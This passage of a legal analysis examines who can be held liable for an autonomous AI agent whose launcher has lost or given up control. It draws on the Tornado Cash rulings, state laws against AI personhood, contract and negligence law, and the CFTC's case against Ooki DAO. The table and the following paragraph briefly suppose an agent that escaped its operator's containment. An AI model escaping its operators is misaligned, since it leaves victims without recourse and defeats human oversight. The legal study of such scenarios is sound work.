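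The court ruled narrowly and left open whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" or had an "interest" in the smart contracts. It accepted that people could own some changeable smart contracts and that an operator could use one to make an ordinary contract with a customer. Many DAOs can still control their software or exclude users, and the law firm BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* suggests that the court's reasoning would not protect them.

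A federal court in Florida had reached the opposite result in October 2023, holding that Tornado Cash was an "association" and that its smart contracts were blocked property. CryptoSlate's *US Court vacates Tornado Cash sanctions ruling, orders Florida case dismissal* reports that an appeals court set this judgment aside after the government lifted the sanctions, so the two appeals courts never issued conflicting rulings.

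The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on March 21, 2025. It said it was using its discretion and cited "novel legal and policy issues", according to WorldECR's *Treasury lifts sanctions on crypto mixer Tornado Cash following legal challenge* (2025). The same day, the U.S. Department of Justice told the trial court that nothing remained to decide (*Notice*, 2025). The plaintiffs disagreed because the Treasury could impose the sanctions again. In April, the judge sided with them, declared the designation unlawful and permanently barred the Treasury from enforcing it, according to Bitcoinist's *Crypto Privacy Victory*.

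*Van Loon* interprets a sanctions statute and binds only the federal trial courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, but other judges may find its definition of property persuasive. If a court applies that definition to an ownerless agent, the result depends on which part of the agent the court is considering.

Unlike the Tornado Cash pools, the agent's own code runs on rented computers, and a host can unplug it, like the vending machine. The launcher may also own the copyright in the parts they wrote. The model is open-weight, but whoever operates the machine controls the copy running on it.

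The example agent keeps its ether at an ordinary address, which has no code. It could instead use a contract wallet, a smart contract that releases money when it receives an instruction signed with the agent's key. A court following *Van Loon* could find that the wallet's code is not property if nobody can change it. If a committee can replace the code, the code could be property, and the committee would be a controller.

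The ether in the wallet is a separate asset from the code. Willett said that nobody could control the ether in the Tornado Cash pools, but he also described North Korean users as "retrieving their assets" from the pools. The second description is more accurate because each depositor had a password that released their money, so property held by ownerless code can evidently still have an owner.

An agent's sealed key makes ownership harder to establish, because no person has a password. A defendant could argue that if nobody can exclude others from the ether, nobody can own it. But people buy and sell ether every day, and if the agent paid some to a person, that person could own it. Nobody could acquire a Tornado Cash pool this way. The example agent's ether is more like gold in a shipwreck too deep to reach, which is still property even if divers never recover it.

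### State laws against AI personhood

Some US states have tried to settle the question of capacity by statute. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counted at least nine legislatures that had considered or passed laws denying AI systems consciousness, legal personhood or moral status. Idaho's was the first to become law, in 2022. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) recounts that the Idaho bill's sponsor warned of orangutans with legal rights and trees that own themselves. Under Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), AI "shall not be granted personhood", but the statute does not affect companies that the state already recognized. North Dakota passed a similar law in 2023.

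Utah's law is more detailed. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) prohibits any governmental entity from granting or recognizing legal personhood in AI, and the Utah Code (2024) defines personhood as a person's legal rights and obligations. Courts count as governmental entities, so a Utah judge could not treat the example agent as an owner or a debtor. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) argues that the law is vague and unconstitutional, and the case was still pending in June 2026.

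Tennessee joined these states in April 2026. FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *HB 849* (2025), shows that the definition of "person" in the state's code now excludes AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware and any type of machine. Oklahoma's House passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March, but HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that it did not advance in the Senate. The Regulatory Review listed bills in Missouri, South Carolina and Washington as pending in June, although its list was already out of date on Tennessee. Missouri's bill would also bar AI systems from owning property, according to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban marrying AI systems granting legal personhood*.

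The most relevant proposal is the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, because it deals directly with an agent's assets. Representative Thad Claggett introduced it in September 2025, and the Ohio Senate's status page, *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*, still listed the bill in a House committee in August 2026. It will lapse unless the legislature passes it before the 2025–2026 session ends.

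The bill has three provisions that would affect the example agent:

- The law would not recognize an AI system as able to own, control or hold title to property, including digital assets.
- Assets that an AI system generates or manages would be "attributed to the person responsible" for its development, deployment or operation.
- An AI system could not be liable, and any attempt to hold it liable would be void.

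The second provision would help an enforcer who has found the launcher. The launcher could not avoid a judgment by claiming that the ether belonged to the agent, and the claimant would not have to prove where each coin came from. A general ban on AI personhood, like Idaho's, rules out the agent as owner but does not establish who the owner is.

If nobody can identify who launched an agent, the Ohio bill would attribute the agent's money to an unknown person. The bill could also create disputes when different people developed, deployed and operated the agent. Its wording is so broad that if a thief's agent were managing ether it had stolen, a literal reading would attribute the victim's ether to the thief. A court would probably avoid this by reading the provision as a rule about responsibility, but the legislature could prevent the problem by adding that victims keep their claims.

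A rule that voids attempts to hold an AI system liable would block a lawsuit against the agent. It should not block an in rem proceeding against the ether, because that kind of proceeding does not require the ether or the agent to be a legal person. The ban on recognizing an agent's control is harder to make sense of. A judge can refuse to give that control any legal effect, but the agent can still sign a transfer, so a seizure order has to account for that.

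Others would instead let agents own property so that victims have something to collect. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) quotes a 2025 proposal by Hadfield and Koh under which an agent could be sued in its own name and would have assets that a court could seize. Brensing's own version places the agent in an operating company beneath a holding company that people control. A claimant would know whom to sue without first having to find whoever launched the agent. An agent can also pay a judgment, which ordinary property cannot do.

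Chesterman objects that personhood would shift liability away from the people who now bear it and encourage them to put their risks into an AI system. A launcher could give an agent $10,000, let it cause $3 million in losses and leave the victims to divide whatever remained. The sponsor of Oklahoma's bill gave a similar reason for it. The proposal also works only if a court can reach the agent's assets, as Hadfield and Koh recognize. A court cannot reach the example agent's ether, and making the agent the legal owner would not give the court the key needed to move it.

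## Finding a responsible person behind the agent

Enforcers usually look for a person first, even when they can see the agent's assets on the ledger. If the example agent's holdings fall short of what the customers lost, a judgment in personam would make the launcher liable for the rest. The launcher may have a backup of the key or know where the agent runs. The prospect of a fine or prison may also deter others from launching similar agents.

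The law normally traces harm done by an object to a person, as Alexander, Simon and Pinard explain in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025). If a car's brakes fail, the claim goes to the manufacturer. If the law cannot trace the harm to anyone, it treats the event as an "act of god".

A person can be liable without being a controller, someone who can stop the agent now, because liability depends mostly on what they did earlier. A launcher who destroys the only copy of a key is still liable for any wrong they committed by launching the agent, but their lack of control limits what a court can usefully order. A US court will not hold someone in civil contempt for failing to do the impossible, but a launcher who says they cannot stop the agent has to produce evidence. Published code and a valid attestation would be better evidence than the launcher's word.

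### When the agent's acts count as its user's

Contract law requires the least proof about the launcher's state of mind. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute that nearly every US state has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without a person reviewing each step. Such a program can form a contract with a person or another program even if no human on its side knows about the deal. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule but requires the program's action to be legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) explains that the decision to deploy the system for transactions supplies the necessary intent.

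Suppose a customer of the example agent wins a trade and the agent fails to pay the $5,000 it owes. To hold the launcher liable, the customer has to prove that the launcher used the agent to trade with the public, but not that the launcher knew about this trade or could have stopped it. A programmer who only wrote open-source code that the launcher later used would not be liable on this basis, because the agent was not trading for the programmer. A customer who lost money on a trade that the agent carried out as promised would also get no damages for breach of contract.

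UETA does not specify how long a program remains someone's electronic agent. A launcher who sealed the key a year ago could argue that nobody was using the agent when it made the trade. The act's official commentary calls an electronic agent a tool and says that a person who uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. A court could reasonably decide that someone who set a program to trade indefinitely is still using it, especially if they get a share of the profits. The launcher would have a better argument if somebody else had taken over the agent and rewritten its instructions.

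In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that its website's chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument, according to *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, a law-firm article by Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026). But the airline still ran the chatbot, so the decision is only limited help against someone who launched an agent and has lost control of it.

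### Negligence and product liability

In a negligence case, the claimant has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused a foreseeable kind of loss. The defendant need not have known about the particular loss or had control when it happened. The careless act could be launching an agent that cannot be stopped and sells risky trades. Giving up the key could count against the launcher, since a careful person might have kept a way to shut the agent down or programmed it to expire.

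Lee and colleagues explain that under California's AB 316, enacted in October 2025, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI cannot defend a civil case by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault. The claimant must still prove every part of their case, because the statute does not make anyone automatically liable for harm involving AI.

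The customers' larger problem is that they lost only money. Many US states do not allow negligence claims for purely financial losses unless the parties had a special relationship, such as adviser and client, so the claim could fail even if the launcher was plainly careless. A fraud claim usually avoids this restriction, but the customers would have to prove that the launcher knew the agent's statements were false or was reckless about whether they were true.

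Product liability suits an agent without a controller in one respect, because a carmaker can be liable for a car it no longer controls. A claimant who alleges a defective design usually has to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk, but does not have to show that the manufacturer knew about the defect. For an AI agent, the alternative design might include a spending limit or an off switch.

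Courts traditionally treated software as information or a service, which kept it outside product liability. Gervais and Nay observe that judges in recent AI cases have begun to consider how companies design their systems and what uses they can foresee. A federal court in Florida let several claims proceed on this basis in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a wrongful-death case about a 14-year-old who used a Character.AI chatbot. This early ruling did not decide whether the company was liable.

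The example agent's customers would still struggle to bring a product liability claim, because product liability usually covers injury and property damage, not lost investments. It also applies mainly to businesses that sell or distribute products, so it may not cover an individual who launched one agent. A hospital would have a better claim if a commercially supplied agent damaged its equipment.

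### Aiding and abetting after *Risley v. Uniswap*

Uniswap is a decentralized exchange whose smart contracts hold pools of tokens and swap one token for another at a price set by a formula. In 2022, Nessa Risley and five other investors sued its developer, Uniswap Labs, along with the company's chief executive, Hayden Adams, and several of its financial backers. The investors had lost money on 38 "scam tokens" whose issuers they could not identify. In some of the scams, the issuer promoted a token to raise its price and then sold a large holding.

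Judge Katherine Polk Failla dismissed the federal securities claims in 2023. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld that decision in *Nessa Risley v. Universal Navigation Inc* (2025), an order that is not binding precedent. To be liable as a seller under the Securities Act, a defendant must have passed title to the buyer or successfully solicited the purchase for financial gain. Uniswap's developers had done neither, because they had written general code and other people had supplied the tokens. The appeals court sent the state-law claims back to Failla.

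The investors then argued that Uniswap Labs and Adams had aided and abetted the issuers' fraud. Under New York law they had to show that there was a fraud and that the defendants actually knew about it and substantially assisted it. Failla dismissed the case on March 2, 2026, and the investors cannot refile the same claims. Perkins Coie's *New York District Court Dismisses ‘Scam Token’ State Law Claims Against Creators* says she recognized that the investors had pursued Uniswap because they did not know who the issuers were.

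The investors alleged that about 98 percent of the tokens traded through Uniswap's interface were scams, according to Croke Fairchild's *Platform ≠ Participant* (2026), a lawyer's commentary on the case. Failla held that general knowledge of fraud was not enough. The investors needed to show that the defendants knew about these particular frauds in time to help or conceal them, and complaints that arrived after the losses did not show that. Creating a marketplace that many people could use lawfully was not substantial assistance either.

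According to National Law Review's *Token Fraud Decision Sets Limits on Crypto Platform Liability* (2026), a failure to act can count as assisting a fraud only if the defendant intended the inaction to help the fraud, or consciously and recklessly violated a duty to act.

This reasoning protects the people who supply an ownerless agent's tools more than it protects the launcher. The developer of the example agent's open-weight model released software that anyone can use for many purposes. The company that rents the agent a computer is in a similar position, at least until someone reports the agent. Even after a report, customers seeking damages from the host would probably have to show that it had a duty to act or meant to help. An order to switch off the computer would not require proof that the host was at fault.

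The launcher's position is different because in *Risley* a third party committed the fraud. The investors compared Uniswap to the maker of a defective self-driving car. Failla thought Uniswap was more like a carmaker whose customer uses the car to rob a bank. The example has no third party like the bank robber, because the launcher's own program sold the trades.

If the launcher designed the agent to deceive customers, they committed the fraud themselves and used the agent as a tool. If they did not, an aiding and abetting claim could also fail because the agent may not be legally capable of fraud, which would leave no fraud to assist. English criminal law also requires an accessory to intend to assist or encourage the crime, although even slight encouragement can be enough, as Krook explains in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026).

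It also matters whether the launcher receives money from the agent. The investors' unjust enrichment claim failed partly because Uniswap Labs collected no trading fees during the period in question. Croke Fairchild suggests that developers who collect fees or can change their code may get less protection from *Risley*. A launcher who takes 10 percent of the example agent's profits could not argue that they received nothing from its trades.

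### Unlicensed money transmission and *United States v. Storm*

A federal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1960, makes it a crime to knowingly run, control or own an unlicensed money transmitting business. One part applies when the business transmits money that the defendant knows came from a crime or that someone intends to use to support unlawful activity. Prosecutors relied on this part against Roman Storm, the Tornado Cash developer. Before the trial, Failla, who is also the judge in Storm's case, ruled that a business can transmit money without controlling its customers' funds.

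Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025) lists three conspiracy charges against Storm: laundering money, operating an unlicensed money transmitting business and violating sanctions. The developers had given up the power to change the Tornado Cash pools, but prosecutors argued that the business also included the website through which many customers used the pools. In August 2025, the jury convicted Storm on the money transmitting charge and could not agree on the other two.

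Storm has asked Failla to acquit him on the ground that the evidence was legally insufficient, and she heard arguments in April 2026. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that she had still not ruled in August, when she postponed the retrial on the other two charges to April 26, 2027. The money transmitting conviction carries up to five years in prison, according to the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group that supports Storm.

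According to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*, the group told the court that upholding the conviction would give the government "unlimited power to prosecute any software developer whose code is later misused". That claim goes too far, because the prosecution still had to prove what Storm knew and that he joined in running a business. Someone who publishes code and does nothing further would be much harder to convict.

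After this verdict, a launcher who gives up one power but keeps others still risks prosecution. If the example agent's launcher sealed the key but kept paying for the website, answering complaints and collecting profits, a prosecutor could argue they were still running the business. A launcher who left on the first day and had no reason to expect a crime would have a better defence. A conspiracy charge also requires an agreement with another person, so it would not work against someone who acted alone.

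The example agent may not be a money transmitter, because it sells trades to its customers and does not move their money to other people. The CFTC's registration rules fit it better. A prosecutor would find section 1960 more useful against an agent that mixed or forwarded crypto for the public.

Congress may also change the law. The House of Representatives passed the CLARITY Act 294 to 134 in July 2025, but the Senate had not passed it when Croke Fairchild wrote in March 2026. The bill would protect "non-controlling blockchain developers" from registration requirements. It is not clear that this would cover someone who launches an agent to sell trades. If it did, people who launch agents would have a reason to give up control of them, and victims could find it harder to get anyone to stop an agent.

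### Attribution without status, and the responsibility gap

Gervais and Nay offer a general reason to hold people responsible for what their agents do. They distinguish an AI system's status (whether it is a legal person) from attribution (whose intent and responsibility its conduct represents). Courts already attribute employees' knowledge and intent to companies, which have no minds. A court could similarly attribute an agent's conduct to the person who deployed it without recognizing the agent as a person. This would work even in Utah, where judges cannot recognize AI personhood.

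They propose five factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional:

- how far the system went beyond what a person told it to do
- whether it kept pursuing a goal when it met obstacles
- whether its design encouraged people to rely on it
- how well anyone can explain its behaviour
- where and with whom it was used

Gervais and Nay tested an AI agent's persistence by asking it to build a web server with a login system and introducing problems such as missing software and corrupted settings. In 50 trials the agent sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. They argue that courts infer purpose from this kind of behaviour in people. The experiment supports treating an agent's conduct as purposeful, but it does not show which person should answer for it.

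Other scholars believe that sometimes nobody should be held responsible. Krook traces the term "responsibility gap" to a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias. The argument is that people are responsible for a machine only if they can sufficiently predict and control what it does. Neither the developer of a learning system nor the user who instructs it can predict its actions, and the system is not a legal person, so nobody is responsible. Krook adds that an agent's behaviour may result from instructions from the developer and the user and messages from other agents, which makes it hard to blame any one person.

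This argument is most convincing for crimes that require intent and less convincing for civil claims, because contract law does not require fault and negligence law requires only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable. Anyone who understands leverage could predict that some of the example agent's retail customers would lose their deposits, even though its launcher could not have predicted which customer would lose money on which day.

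Suppose instead that the launcher built an agent to sell weather forecasts, tested it carefully and gave it a spending limit. Eight months later, the agent began selling leveraged trades. If no similar agent had done anything like this, the launcher might not have been negligent, which would leave a responsibility gap. The gap would narrow as more agents behaved this way, because later launchers should have foreseen the risk.

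A legislature could close the gap with strict liability, which makes people liable without fault. The law already does this for wild animals, so a person who keeps a tiger has to pay for the injuries it causes even if they built a good cage. Krook proposes strict liability for users of AI agents when the risk is common knowledge. This would compensate more victims, but it could discourage careful people from launching useful agents.

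Strict liability and attribution don't help if nobody can find the person who launched the agent. Gervais and Nay propose to attribute an agent's conduct to "identifiable human principals", but an ownerless agent may have none. In the example, proving that the launcher was at fault would probably be easier than identifying them.

### Who is still answerable

The six ways in which an agent can lose its controller leave different people to sue or prosecute:

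| What happened to the controller | Who may still be liable | What could defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The launcher is hiding | The launcher | Nobody can identify them |
| The controller died or lost the key | The estate, or the owner who lost the key | The estate has no money, or the deadline for claims has passed |
| The developer abandoned the agent | The developer | Someone else took over the agent and changed what it does |
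| The developer sealed the key | The developer | They took reasonable care, or did not know about the wrongdoing |
| The agent escaped | Its former operator | The operator took reasonable care to contain it |
| Token holders share control | Possibly the holders as a group | The law does not treat them as a group that is liable |

It may be possible to identify a launcher who is hiding. A claimant can often sue an unnamed "John Doe" in a US court and ask for early subpoenas to trading services and hosting companies. Investigators can also trace transactions on the public ledger. In September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld Roman Sterlingov's conviction for operating Bitcoin Fog, a service that hid where bitcoin came from. The court found the forensic evidence linking him to the service reliable enough, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*.

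If the controller has died, customers must act quickly. State law often gives creditors a few months after a published notice, and no more than about a year after the death, to claim debts that arose before the death. Claims over trades made after the death are harder because the executor could argue that a dead person is not using an electronic agent, and UETA does not settle the point. A negligence claim avoids that argument because the careless act came before the death, but it is still subject to the restriction on recovering purely financial losses.

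The former operator of an escaped agent is usually known and may have insurance. Contract law is unlikely to help the agent's customers, because the operator did not deploy the escaped copy to trade with anyone. The customers would instead have to show that the operator ignored a known risk of escape or used weak safeguards. An operator who took reasonable precautions might owe them nothing.

The search for a responsible person can therefore fail if the launcher left no usable trace, the estate has closed, or a careful operator was not at fault. A judgment against a launcher who has no money hardly helps the customers either. In each case, the $3.0 million that the agent holds may be their only source of compensation.

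## Suing an unincorporated group, as in the CFTC case against Ooki DAO

An enforcer who cannot find an individual may still be able to sue a group. US courts have long heard cases against clubs, unions and other groups that never registered as companies. In September 2022 the CFTC sued Ooki DAO on this basis. The DAO had no office, no officers and mostly anonymous members. The agency won a penalty and an order to take down the DAO's website, although nobody appeared in court for the DAO.

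The DAO's business was much like the example agent's. Its software let the US public make leveraged bets on crypto prices, and the DAO had not registered with the CFTC. The important difference is that people controlled Ooki DAO's software by voting.

### How a company became a DAO

Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner founded bZeroX, a limited liability company. From June 2019, it ran the bZx Protocol, a set of smart contracts on Ethereum. Users put up crypto as collateral, borrowed more from a pool that other users had funded, and bet on whether one crypto asset would rise or fall against another. The company charged fees and ran a website through which customers reached the protocol. It also held "Administrator Keys", which let it update the code, pause trading and direct the money held in the smart contracts. Judge William Orrick of the US District Court for the Northern District of California summarized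 these facts from the CFTC's complaint in his *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (2022).

In August 2021 the company transferred the protocol and the keys to a DAO, which later took the name Ooki DAO. Holders of the DAO's tokens now decided how to use the keys. A proposal usually began on the DAO's online forum and went to a non-binding "snapshot vote". If it had enough support, token holders held a binding vote on the blockchain. Customers could make the same trades as before, and their fees went into the DAO's treasury. The CFTC alleged that the founders transferred control to make the business "enforcement-proof".

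On September 22, 2022, the CFTC announced a settlement with bZeroX, Bean and Kistner, who agreed to pay $250,000. The settlement covered the company's conduct and also held the two founders responsible, as members of the DAO, for what the DAO did after the transfer. On the same day, the agency sued the DAO itself in federal court in San Francisco.

The lawsuit alleged three violations of the Commodity Exchange Act and the CFTC's regulations. A leveraged commodity trade with a retail customer must take place on a registered exchange, unless the customer actually receives the commodity within 28 days or another exception applies. A business that takes orders for such trades must register as a futures commission merchant, a kind of broker, and check its customers' identities. The CFTC alleged that Ooki DAO had done none of this. The example agent hasn't either, so the CFTC could allege the same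 three violations against it if the act covers it.

### Serving the papers through a chat box

A court cannot proceed against a defendant until the claimant has served the lawsuit, which means formally delivering the papers. The CFTC could find no one with authority to accept them for Ooki DAO. It told Orrick that it had already sent them through the help chat box and the discussion forum on the DAO's website, and asked him to allow service by those methods. Someone soon posted on the forum to acknowledge the lawsuit and discuss what to do next. Orrick granted the request.

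Four groups then asked to be heard as amici curiae, or "friends of the court", who can make arguments without becoming parties. They were LeXpunK, a community of lawyers and software developers; the DeFi Education Fund; and the investment firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz. Orrick treated their briefs as requests to reconsider his decision.

The amici argued that a chat box was not a reasonable way to reach the people who voted, and that the CFTC should have identified and served individual token holders. At a hearing on December 7, the CFTC disclosed that Bean and Kistner still held tokens, and Orrick ordered the agency to serve them as well. Their lawyer accepted the papers for them only as individuals and said neither man was allowed to vote his tokens any more.

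Orrick upheld the service in an order on December 20. California's rule for serving unincorporated associations involves mailing a copy to the group's last known address, but Ooki DAO had never had an address. Orrick therefore used the state's fallback rule, which allows any method reasonably calculated to give actual notice. He relied on a 2002 appeals court decision, *Rio Properties*, that allowed a claimant to serve a business by email when the business had arranged to be contacted only that way. Ooki DAO had likewise chosen the chat box and forum as its channels to the public. Its token holders also controlled the website and voted in response to what they read on the forum.

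There was good evidence that the method had worked. Forum members discussed the case, the DAO's Twitter account posted about it, and token holders held a snapshot vote on how to respond.

A claimant could send papers to the example agent through its customer chat in the same way. But if an AI model answers the chat, a reply shows only that the software received the message, and possibly no person has read it. The claimant would then have to rely on the rules for notifying unknown people, without the evidence of actual notice that made Orrick's decision easy to defend.

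### Whether a DAO is a "person"

The CFTC's case depended on an argument with four premises:

1. The Commodity Exchange Act binds any "person" who does certain things.
2. The act defines "person" to include associations.
3. An association is a group of people who have joined together by consent for a common purpose.
4. Ooki DAO's token holders were such a group.

If all four are true, the act binds Ooki DAO. The first is clear from the statute. The critics focused on the other three, though they disagreed about which definition of an association the court should use.

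**What "association" means in the act.** Congress included associations in the act's definition of "person" but did not define "association". LeXpunK argued that the court should choose the meaning that best suited the act's regulatory scheme. Other amici applied a California definition or a general federal one. Orrick postponed this dispute in 2022 because it concerned the DAO's liability, and the only question then was whether the CFTC could serve and sue the DAO. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023), he found that the DAO met both definitions, so he did not need to choose between them.

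CFTC Commissioner Summer Mersinger had disputed the same premise when she dissented from the decision to sue. She objected that nothing in the act made people liable for voting with their tokens, and that her colleagues had borrowed their theory from state-law disputes over contracts and torts. She would have charged the founders with aiding and abetting, which the act expressly allows. Orrick's use of a federal definition partly resolves her objection, because the result no longer depends on state law. But that definition also comes from outside the act, from cases about whether a group can sue or be sued in its own name.

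**A common lawful purpose.** California defines an unincorporated association as two or more people "joined by mutual consent for common lawful purpose". Andreessen Horowitz cited decisions in which California courts refused to treat street gangs as associations, and argued that a business accused of illegal trading could not be one either. Orrick replied that running a platform for leveraged trades is lawful for anyone who follows the regulations. The token holders' common purpose was to govern the software and spend the treasury, and they could have done both lawfully.

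This answer would not work against a group that had set up an agent purely to defraud people. California's definition requires a lawful purpose, so such a group could escape it because its purpose was worse than Ooki DAO's. The federal definition has no such requirement, but federal procedure allows a claimant to rely on it only to enforce a federal right. The CFTC could therefore use it against the fraudulent group, but customers suing for fraud under state law could not.

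**Whether token holders are a group.** Paradigm and the DeFi Education Fund argued that a DAO is a technology, and that suing one is like trying to hold the internet liable. Judge Orrick thought the comparison was wrong "at least in this specific case". He reasoned that the CFTC could have sued bZeroX for how it used the keys to the protocol, and that the token holders took on the same power when the company handed them the keys.

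The same two amici argued that people who vote at different times, and often against each other, have not agreed to join anything. Orrick distinguished consent to belong to a group from consent to each of its decisions. A token holder who lost a vote had still chosen to take part, and one who didn't want the power could sell the token or give it away. This is convincing for people who voted, since voting is good evidence that a person wanted to help govern the DAO.

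The argument is less convincing for people who only held tokens. The CFTC's complaint defined the DAO as the holders who had voted. Mersinger considered this arbitrary because someone who voted once, perhaps for better safeguards, would belong to the group while a much larger holder who never voted would not. She warned that the rule would discourage people from taking part in governance. She also objected that the agency was making policy through a lawsuit without first publishing a proposed standard for public comment.

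Orrick reasoned that token holders who never voted still made up the DAO, along with those who did, because neither the complaint nor the amici gave any reason to hold a token other than being able to vote. Another obvious reason is to sell the token later at a higher price. A court that heard evidence about why people had bought a particular token might well exclude those who bought it only to resell.

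Under California's test, a court also considers whether fairness requires it to recognize the group as a legal entity. Orrick found that it did because the protocol was unregistered in violation of federal law, as the CFTC alleged, and "someone must be responsible". Fairness alone would not have been enough, but he had already identified a group of people with a common purpose and a common name.

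The DAO never responded to the lawsuit, as the amici had predicted. They argued that the CFTC had designed the case to end without a real defence. Orrick thought that the DAO knew about the lawsuit and had made a "strategic decision" to stay away. He therefore accepted the facts in the complaint as true, as courts normally do in a default judgment. Four well-funded opponents had briefed the legal questions, but nobody tested the CFTC's evidence about how much control the votes gave. A token holder in a later case could dispute that evidence, and other judges don't have to follow the ruling because it came from a trial court.

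### The penalty and the order to web hosts

Before entering judgment on June 8, 2023, Orrick had to decide whether the court had jurisdiction over the DAO. The Commodity Exchange Act allows the CFTC to serve defendants anywhere in the country, so he considered the DAO's contacts with the United States as a whole, not just with California. He found enough contacts because the protocol was open to US customers, some token holders had voted from the United States, Kistner had acted for the DAO while in the country, and Bean had advertised the protocol on Twitter. The CFTC could make a similar argument about the example agent, which sells its trades to US retail customers. Those customers would have a harder time suing in a state court, because they would need to show that the agent had contacts with that state.

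The penalty was $643,542. The law allowed $214,514 for each violation, and Orrick multiplied this by the three provisions the DAO had broken. The total did not depend on how many trades the DAO had arranged or how much its customers had lost. The same calculation for the example agent would give a penalty of about a fifth of the customers' $3.0 million loss, and the money would go to the government.

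Ooki DAO's customers received nothing under the judgment, although the act lets the CFTC ask a court to order restitution for people who lost money. Under the federal rules, a default judgment cannot exceed what the complaint demanded or differ from it in kind. An agency that expects no one to appear in court for an AI agent should therefore ask for restitution, and every other order it may need, in its original complaint.

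The *Judgment* (2023) of the US District Court for the Northern District of California permanently bars Ooki DAO from offering leveraged commodity trades outside a registered exchange, acting as an unregistered futures commission merchant, and operating as such a merchant without a programme to identify customers. It also bars the DAO from trading futures and similar products for itself or anyone else, and from taking people's money for that purpose. With narrow exceptions, the DAO may not apply to register with the CFTC, so it cannot make the business lawful by registering later.

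Other parts of the judgment deal with the website. Orrick ordered the DAO to remove every page that offered the trades, at ooki.com or anywhere else, and to send removal requests to its web host and domain registrar. He expected that the DAO might ignore this as it had ignored the lawsuit, so he also addressed the companies directly. Any business that provides web hosting or domain registration to the DAO in the United States, and has actual notice of the order, must do three things:

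- remove the offending pages that are within its control
- preserve all documents related to the site and to any near-identical copy
- tell the CFTC's lawyers about any other website that the DAO runs

The amici opposed removing the website. Orrick had asked the CFTC for a further brief on whether its complaint had given the DAO fair warning that it might lose the site. He decided that it had, because the CFTC had described the website in the complaint as the public's way into the protocol and had asked for an order to stop the violations. He added that removing the site might be the only way to give that order "any effect".

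He was probably right about the website's importance, since few retail customers know how to use a smart contract without one. But the smart contracts are on Ethereum, and neither a web host nor a registrar can remove them. A skilled user can send transactions directly to the contracts, and anyone can build a new website with a foreign host. The DAO could have paused trading with its Administrator Keys, but the judgment did not name any individual who had to use them. According to the CFTC's complaint, the platform was still operating at the time of the judgment.

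It is unclear whether the CFTC has collected any of the penalty. The DAO owes the money, but the judgment does not identify a bank account, a blockchain address or a person from whom officials could take it. The token holders collectively controlled the treasury, without a company as intermediary. The $250,000 settlement was a much more practical source of payment because it named two people and a company. Any benefit the CFTC got from suing the DAO came mainly through web hosts and registrars.

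To stop the example agent, the CFTC would also have to ask for a differently worded order, one that covered the agent's computing as well as its webpages. Web hosts and registrars could take down its sales page, but if the order covered only webpages, the agent could keep running, publish a new page and sign up more customers.

### When token holders are partners

An unpaid judgment against a DAO is more useful if the claimant can collect from the people behind it. Orrick doubted that the CFTC could make individual token holders pay a sum it was seeking from the treasury, but he didn't have to decide because the agency had sued only the group. Private claimants have tried to hold individuals liable by alleging that a DAO is a general partnership.

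In California, as in most states, two or more people form a general partnership when they carry on a business for profit as co-owners. They don't need to register the partnership or even intend to form one. Each partner is liable for all of the partnership's debts, although a claimant normally has to exhaust the partnership's own assets first. Token holders who never thought of themselves as business partners could therefore lose much more than the price of their tokens.

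The first major test involved the same protocol. In November 2021 a hacker tricked one of its developers into revealing a private key and stole about $55 million in crypto. Users who lost money sued the DAO, its founders and some of its investors for negligence in *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*. In March 2023 Larry Burns, a federal judge in San Diego, let the negligence claim proceed. He held that the users had alleged enough facts to show a general partnership among the token holders, who could vote on the business and share in its treasury. Orrick cited the case in his June order as one of several lawsuits that described the protocol in similar terms.

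*Samuels v. Lido DAO* extended the idea to large investment firms. Lido pools people's ether and stakes it, which means committing it to help run the Ethereum network in return for rewards. Andrew Samuels bought Lido's tokens on an exchange, lost money and sued under federal securities law. In November 2024 Judge Vince Chhabria, of the same court as Orrick, held that Samuels had adequately alleged that Lido DAO was a general partnership. He held that Samuels had also adequately alleged that three investors were partners, because the complaint described them as taking an active part in running it. He dismissed the claims against a fourth investor, Robot Ventures, because the complaint included too little about what it did.

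Two of the three investors were Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz. As amici in the Ooki case, both had argued that the CFTC had failed to identify any individual who was liable under the act, and Paradigm had also argued that voting on a DAO's governance should not be enough to create liability. *Samuels* does not directly contradict them, because it involved a different statute and participation that went beyond a few votes. But it does show that a large investor risks liability by helping to run a DAO that has no corporate form.

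Both decisions came early in the litigation, when judges assume that the claimant's allegations are true, and neither required a token holder to pay anything. Partnership law is also narrower than the law of associations because it requires people to co-own a business for profit. Volunteers who voted on the settings of a free research agent might be an association without being partners.

### The example agent with and without token holders

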